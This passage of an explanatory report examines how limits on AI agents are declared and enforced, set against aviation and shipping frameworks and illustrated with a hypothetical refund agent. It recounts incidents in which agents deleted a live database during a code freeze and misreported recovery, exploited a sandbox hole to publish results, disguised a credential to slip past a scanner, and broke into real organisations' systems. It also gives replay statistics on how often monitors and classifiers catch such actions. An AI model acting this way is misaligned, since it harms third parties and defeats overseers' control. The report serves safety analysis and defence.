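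The imaginary retailer's refund agent could have all three gaps. Its developers might limit it to "simple complaints", which no software can measure. They might record the language of each ticket without stopping the agent from handling tickets in Polish. And because the gateway blocks refunds above 200 pounds, staff might assume smaller refunds are justified.

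## Declared limits in deployed AI agents

The retailer can put "refund no more than 200 pounds" in four places: a policy document for its staff, the prompt that the refund agent's model receives with each ticket, the model's training, and the gateway that checks tool calls. The same rule provides a very different guarantee in each place.

| Place | What has to happen for it to work | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
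|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | People read it and set up the agent to match | Staff know who answers for a breach | Whether the agent behaves any differently |
| Prompt | The model follows the text | The model received the limit | Compliance, above all late in a long task |
| Training | The model acquires a habit of staying within its authority | Nothing in a single case, at best a lower rate of breaches | This retailer's figure of 200 pounds, and the habits of the next version |
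| Enforcement point | Ordinary code checks the call | No refund above 200 pounds passes through it | Calls that go round it, and mistakes below the limit |

Tesla's manual was a policy document in this sense. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what happens when an AI agent's limits depend on each of these places.

### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, ran a 12-day experiment with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software in the browser. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent still deleted a live company database with thousands of entries.

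Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduces, and wrote that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The agent could delete the data because it had access to the production database, which held real data, while it was doing development work. The freeze was an instruction, and apparently nothing outside the model enforced it.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but according to Fortune (2025), he then recovered the data manually. The agent's much-quoted admission of a "catastrophic error in judgment" is poor evidence of the cause because the model produced it afterwards, under questioning.

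Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback, and building a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes without risk to live code. With the databases separated, an agent can still ignore a freeze, but it should damage only a development copy. The planning mode comes closer to enforcing the freeze itself. The Stack quotes Lemkin asking how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders". Separate databases are a good answer because they make the safety of production data depend less on the agent's obedience.

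### Results that were meant for Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

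Here the limit was in the prompt, and a sandbox also enforced it in effect by blocking external access. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then published its entry. Earlier models had stopped trying when the sandbox blocked them, which was part of why it had seemed secure.

OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but publishing, like sending an e-mail, is hard to undo. Other contestants had already seen the entry, and six later record submissions cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

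In another task, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential, so the model disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognised it. It wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to assess what a whole sequence of actions is leading to, because each step can look acceptable on its own. Ten refunds of 20 pounds pose the same problem, but a counter can catch those, whereas recognising a workaround takes some judgement.

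OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no percentages. OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. That rating seems too lenient for one of them, a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine and did no damage only because it timed out.

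### "You do not have internet access"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that three Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

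All three models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, none of them had internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the network open. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look.

So the declared limit was a false claim about the environment. The difference between a claim and an instruction matters for the refund agent too. If its prompt says "you cannot issue refunds above 200 pounds" and a refund of 750 pounds goes through, the model might reasonably infer that the payment service is a test version. The instruction "do not issue refunds above 200 pounds" would still apply whatever the payment service did.

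Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems and stopped after identifying a real company.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. When researchers replayed the newest model's run from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. Mythos 5 had also discounted evidence that it was dealing with real systems. When separate copies of the model were shown its tool call results one at a time, they judged 79 percent of the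 results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for about 1 percent.

The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it then broke into a third party's machine.

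Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation, and deployed a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to check that the network is closed, state what is in scope, and phrase boundaries as instructions.

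METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating all four incidents. It published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report concerns the pace of research and is separate from the investigation.

The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products, so the incidents reveal more about prompts and training than about what a customer would experience.

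### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of training

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. The limit at issue was the scope a user had authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

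In the other cases, the companies added controls around a model. Here OpenAI kept the model from the public and plans to investigate what caused the regression.

The same model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Jain described balancing the two as difficult. For example, if a customer leaves out the order number, a lazy refund agent passes the ticket to staff at once. A persistent one might find the order with a helpful search by name, or it might unhelpfully read through other customers' orders until one fits. Training that rewards finishing the task may encourage both kinds of search.

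Training can also make an agent's behavior much worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version trained this way carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the released models Anthropic tested did so.

### How often stated limits hold

Anthropic's replays of the incidents are among the most direct measurements of compliance. Researchers restarted a model partway through its run, changed what it had just read, and recorded what it did next.

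| Model | Text added before the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | Stopped in 0% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, one turn earlier | Stopped in 55% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, immediately before | Stopped in 90% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted on the real company's site in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access is not permitted | Acted in 23%, almost always only to read |
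| Opus 4.7 | A firmer prohibition in the user's message | Acted in 0% |

The reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. These runs lasted hundreds or thousands of actions, so a limit stated once at the start would have been far back in the run. An operator can repeat the limit before each risky step, but Mythos 5 still carried on in one replay out of ten when this was done.

The zero in the last row is encouraging, but the true breach rate may be higher. The percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 replays per condition, and if that is the number, a true rate of up to about 6 percent could still produce no breaches. But the replays begin with a model already doing something harmful, which probably makes compliance look worse than it would be in a fresh session.

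The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the released predecessor of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, in simulated security exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack through other people's software in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. GPT-6 Astra made some of these attacks after its instructions had stated that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was not explicitly forbidden, treating a list of what was allowed as if it were a list of what was banned. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have recognised the simulation.

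Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction. In a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting behaviour in deployment. Still, a retailer that switches to a newer model should repeat its tests, because the new model may not keep to the prompt as well as the old one did.

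Researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task with a specific command and would not be penalised. This worked better than most reminders. When replays began at the point where the model discovered that its target was down, it gave up within four turns every time. Other replays began later in the run, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, and it gave up within ten turns in only 40 percent of them. The refund agent should therefore have a tool for handing a ticket to staff, and the retailer should check that the tool works.

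### What a block would have caught

Anthropic also ran its existing safeguards over the three incidents it disclosed in July. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow. These figures are retrospective estimates, not results from a trial comparing runs with and without blocking.

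A denial rate per action doesn't measure how often an attack would fail, because the agent can try again. In the replays, Mythos 5 often did, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking. If each attempt had an independent 34 percent chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed $1 - 0.66^3$, or about 71 percent, of the time. In practice, a classifier that blocks one attempt will tend to block similar ones, and auto mode asks the user after three denials in a row, so Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5. Retrying doesn't get past a fixed rule, since the gateway rejects a refund of 750 pounds on every attempt.

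Whether a checker can see the model's reasoning also affects what it flags. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterward flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, which kept describing the systems as simulated, and about 50 percent when it couldn't. For the internal research model, seeing the reasoning helped, because the monitor probably wouldn't have noticed the harm if the model hadn't written about it.

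Rules on tool calls, such as Progent's, have produced larger reductions on benchmarks, but those benchmarks tested defenses against hostile text from outside rather than against an agent's own persistence.

### An agent with nobody at the wheel

In the Autopilot crashes, a driver had taken the system onto a road it wasn't designed for. Opus 4.7 looked beyond its intended target on its own, after spending about 1,800 actions on that target without success. Tesla argued in its defence that an attentive driver would supervise the car, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and nobody was monitoring them in real time.

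Agents' speed and the use of many copies make this worse. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses looking for a target. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 all mistook the same real company for the fictional one. Unlike drivers, who choose different roads, copies of an agent that face the same ambiguous ticket may all make the same mistake.

Software has a large advantage over cars because an action can be checked before it happens. A car that detects at 70 mph that it's on the wrong road still has to slow down safely or hand over to a driver. If a check blocks an AI agent's refund, the money stays where it was, and at worst a customer waits. The advantage disappears if the check only raises an alarm. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a training run on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent that should have been offline reached a public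 chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later.

### Limits that people switch off

Strict enforcement may push users to modes that have no enforcement. An agent that stops every few minutes is tiresome, and a programmer can often turn off the checks with a single setting. Experienced users of Claude Code already do so in many of their sessions. Stricter rules could reduce safety overall if they made this more common.

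The companies' conduct gives this argument some support. Anthropic doesn't use its cyber classifiers in security evaluations because they flag so much of the work, and its four incidents happened in evaluations. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its session monitor conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less. In one of the misses OpenAI rated low severity, the model itself started a second coding agent with the checks turned off, although the task didn't require it.

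But the argument applies mainly to controls that interrupt the user. Replit's users lose very little by having a development database separate from the live one, so few have a reason to undo the separation. Claude Code's sandbox even reduced the number of permission prompts. It therefore makes more sense to be strict about what the agent can reach than about when it must ask for permission. It also matters who can turn the controls off. Anthropic is building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

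The retailer's managers can choose the refund agent's mode, although customers can't. If the gateway sends 50 refunds a day to staff and they approve 49, someone will eventually suggest giving the agent the payment password. The retailer would do better to review those approvals each month and raise the limit at the gateway if most were routine refunds of 210 or 220 pounds.

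## Earlier transfers of the idea: aircraft, ships and general AI systems

Regulators have already adapted the ODD to aircraft and ships, and in both fields they had to decide how it relates to the people who share the work with the machine. Other proposals apply the ODD, or a similar idea, to AI models and agents.

### Aircraft: one domain for the system, another for the model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines two domains in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper that gives applicants early notice of what the agency may require. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole AI-based system. The ODD covers only the component that contains the learned model, and it restates the conditions of the OD in finer detail.

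EASA explains that aircraft makers already record the conditions a product is designed for, but less formally than AI requires and in less detail than engineers need to manage a model's training data. For example, the OD of a landing aid might include daylight approaches to paved runways. The ODD of the image recogniser inside it would also have to cover low sun, faded runway paint and a dirty lens, because these affect the images it receives. Engineers use the ODD to select the model's training data and, once the model is in service, to monitor its input data.

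*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes dimensions for the parameters that define the domain, and categories for the data. It contrasts this approach with the one used for cars, where engineers develop an ODD from scenarios, such as a van pulling out. The proposal partly answers Ryan and McDermid's objection that the real domain of a learned component is a set of inputs. But people still choose the dimensions and can miss relevant ones, such as street art that looks like a bus.

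The new terms also add to the confusion over names, because EASA's "operational domain" is roughly what SAE calls an ODD, while ISO uses "operational domain" to mean something else.

For the retailer's refund agent, the OD could be "tickets in English about one order paid for by card", and the ODD would describe the text that reaches the model. Suppose a customer writes one line in English above a long courier notice in Polish. The ticket would count as English, but most of the text the model reads would be Polish. A more detailed definition could limit the share of text in other languages. A retailer that rents its model can't choose the training data, but it can use such a definition to choose test tickets and monitor new ones.

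EASA also describes how people and software divide the work. An allocation scheme contains every task the software may ever take on, and an allocation pattern contains the tasks it has at a given moment. In EASA's example, a system that manages altitude might control only speed during the cruise, but speed, flaps and thrust during the initial climb. A task may pass between the pilot and the software, but only one of them may have it at a time. The retailer needs the same rule, because a member of staff who opens a ticket while the agent is working on it could pay the refund a second time.

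The concept paper covers only software whose actions a person carries out or can override at any time. An agent that pays refunds without supervision would belong to EASA's Level 3. The paper leaves Level 3 and systems built on large language models to later guidance.

### Ships: an envelope and a way out of it

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* gives the code's aim as the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The code is voluntary for now. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), it took effect on 1 July for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and a mandatory version is currently forecast for 2030 and would take effect in 2032.

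The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), defines both an operational envelope and an ODD. The envelope describes the ship's capabilities and limitations. The ODD is the range in which a system can operate as intended, and it includes internal events, such as a failed component, as well as location and weather. Vehicle standards mostly exclude internal faults from the ODD. The maritime version suits software agents better, because an agent's competence also depends on its own condition. For example, a model may no longer follow an initial limit late in a long session.

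A ship that can't stay inside its envelope has to enter a predefined fallback state. If it is outside the envelope but not in a fallback state because of a fault or degraded performance, IMO calls its condition unsafe. The definition of a fallback state sensibly doesn't require a standstill, since a ship that stops its engines may drift towards rocks. A fallback state also requires more planning than a stop, because the "fallback response" includes the procedures for entering the state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering. The retailer would likewise have to plan who reopens a frozen ticket and what they check first.

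Each certified ship carries a record that includes a summary of how tasks are allocated. The code uses "agent" for a human or a computer that performs or supervises control actions, and it divides those actions into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A 750-pound refund could be divided in the same way. The software would look up the order and compare it with the returns policy, a member of staff would decide whether to approve the refund, and the software would pay it.

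The code also treats supervision as a condition that can change. If regulators have approved a remote control centre to operate one ship, they may need to review the approval when the centre takes on a second. The retailer has the same problem if an employee who approves refunds for one agent starts approving them for three. The agents may be as good as before, but each now gets a third of the employee's attention.

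### Khlaaf's domain for general AI models

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, made an early case for giving general AI models an ODD in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf first distinguishes safety from meeting requirements, since an AI system can do what its makers intend and still harm people. A safety assessment therefore has to start from hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm, and estimate how severe and how likely each one is.

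Those estimates depend on where people use the system. A model's wrong answer might do little harm in a pub quiz but serious harm in a cancer diagnosis. Khlaaf argues that most audits of algorithms examine general properties without considering where the algorithms are used, and that a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risk. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not a generic aircraft for every purpose. Khlaaf wants AI assessors to likewise judge a system against specific requirements for each intended use.

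Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application, the users and other people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as its training data or interface), protected characteristics such as race and disability, and assets such as money and data. An assessor picks an application, works through every subcategory, and records the hazards that arise where the categories interact. In one worked example, a skin cancer classifier may miss a cancer on darker skin because its training data underrepresent some groups. Khlaaf grades this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. The assessor then adds safeguards and regrades the hazard until no undesirable risk remains.

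The method is better at finding hazards than at setting limits. It doesn't specify which conditions are inside the domain, so a program couldn't use the completed table to decide whether to accept a ticket. The grades also require a likelihood for each hazard, and Khlaaf leaves working that out to future research.

But the categories can expose problems that an ordinary ODD can miss. The retailer might reasonably exclude tickets in Polish because the agent misreads them. Khlaaf lists language among the protected characteristics, so an assessor would also have to ask what happens to the customers who wrote those tickets. If English speakers get a refund within minutes while Polish speakers wait until morning for a member of staff, the exclusion has reduced the harm from misread tickets but introduced unequal service.

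### The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, starts from the premise that organisations know what their agents can do but have difficulty deciding what each should be authorised to do. The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP) records that decision for one agent system in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent for refunds and recruitment needs two profiles.

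An ACAP has seven sections, from A to G. The first two describe the agent's purpose and its operating context, including users, systems, types of data, languages and jurisdictions. Section C sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and contains a register of consequential events. For each event, the register records why it matters, whether it is reversible, who must approve it and where to escalate it. The other sections cover technical controls, test evidence, monitoring and sign-offs.

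Teams complete the profile in three phases. They design the system and assess its risk, then build the controls and test them in a sandbox, and finally monitor the agent in use. They can't finish a phase until named people have approved the relevant sections. Any later expansion of the agent's authority needs new evidence and new signatures. If the retailer wants to raise the refund limit from 200 to 300 pounds, somebody has to show how the agent performed under the 200-pound limit.

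The playbook requires a technical enforcement point for every authority boundary in Section C, and no critical boundary may depend solely on oversight by another AI system. Teams must also test that they can pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down safely. The checkpoints can be fixed software rules instead of human approvals, which avoids some of the fatigue from constant prompts.

The operating context is less well protected. One passage calls for technical enforcement of the authority boundaries in sections A to C, but the completion test for Section B requires only that the context be documented and accepted. The retailer could write "English" under languages, pass the test, and still have an agent that answers Polish tickets. Tesla's manual similarly declares a condition that the car's controls don't enforce.

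When one agent calls another, the World Economic Forum requires that the second agent take only actions that both are permitted to take, for the duration of that call. An agent that only answers delivery questions therefore can't get a payment by asking the refund agent for one. However, a coordinating agent that passes each ticket to a specialist must hold every permission its specialists need, so an attacker who controls the coordinator can use all of them.

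The playbook also distinguishes agents that stay within one organisation from those that cross into others, where no single authority may control identity and permissions. It reports that Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, draws a similar distinction between deployment settings. If a customer's shopping agent negotiates with the refund agent, for example, each may have a different limit on what it can agree to. The playbook identifies this kind of conflict but offers no general way to resolve it.

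The table compares the two proposals with the vehicle standards.

| Structural choice | Vehicle standards | Khlaaf | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Tree of attributes | Five categories with subcategories | Seven sections, without a tree of conditions |
| Default for unmentioned items | Inside or outside, depending on the mode | No rule, but assessors must consider every listed subcategory | Minimum privilege for actions, no stated rule for conditions |
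| Conditional rules | Limits that depend on other attributes | Hazards from combinations, but no limits | Actions that need a checkpoint or approval |
| Measurable attributes | Units for many conditions | Grades for hazards | Test thresholds, spending caps and rate limits |
| Machine-readable form | Yes, in OpenODD | No, a table for assessors | A future aim |
| Behaviour at exit | Left largely to other rules | Not specified | Slow down, ask a person or shut down |

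### A model without a domain

A general-purpose model seems to have no domain to describe. People use the same model to write poems, contracts and software, and its makers want them to find new uses. A list of the conditions in which it should work would be endless or too vague to test.

Khlaaf replies that nobody has to solve that problem first, because assessors can examine each intended use separately. The retailer's deployment has four tools, one inbox and a known kind of customer, even though the model itself may have no boundary. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, an article from Fraunhofer, a German research institute, adds that the boundary is worth drawing because less automation is generally possible in more open surroundings. Underground trains can run without drivers because their tracks are closed off, whereas security robots in public spaces have to move very slowly. On this view,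 an agent whose owner can't describe its domain should have less freedom to act unsupervised.

The reply works well for the refund agent, though the agent's domain is less closed than a railway. The four tools limit where money can go but not what the agent writes. A customer who asks about a refund for a heater may also ask whether it's safe to leave on beside a cot. A wrong answer could do far more damage than a wrong refund, and the e-mail containing it would pass every check on tools and amounts. The envelope therefore has to specify which subjects the agent may advise on, and only a classifier or a person can check that.

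The reply is weaker for a general assistant with a browser and a shell, because its user decides what to do with it from hour to hour, which makes the deployment almost as open-ended as the model. The supplier could offer narrower modes for particular jobs, each with its own tests, but many customers buy such an assistant because they don't want to choose a mode.

Some risks also come from the model itself, wherever it runs. The World Economic Forum points out that one flaw in a shared model can affect every agent built on it. The OpenAI model that got out of a sandbox to publish a contest entry was operating outside its intended deployment. A profile of the deployment therefore can't replace an assessment of whether the model can leave that deployment and is likely to try.

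### Evidence that the profiles work

Khlaaf's work is a position paper and doesn't include a trial. The World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews with practitioners, and it describes faster deployment and lower risk as outcomes the framework "is intended to deliver". It reports no comparison between companies that used an ACAP and companies that didn't. Some of the parts, such as using controls outside the model to block tool calls, have better evidence, but a company could adopt those without writing a profile.

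EASA has applied its guidance only partially, to examples that include a visual landing system, to check whether developers can meet the objectives. Shipping has the clearest plan for gathering more evidence. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the maritime organisation expects to settle a framework for an "experience building phase", in which it will collect and analyse data on the voluntary code and look for parts that need to change.

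The retailer could check its own profile by running 5,000 old tickets through the agent in a copy of its systems and having staff mark which refunds were wrong. Suppose the profile would have excluded 1,000 of those tickets. If the excluded tickets account for 70 percent of the errors, the agent is much more reliable inside the boundary than outside it. If they account for 20 percent, the agent is just as unreliable inside as outside, and the profile has only reduced the number of tickets the agent handles.
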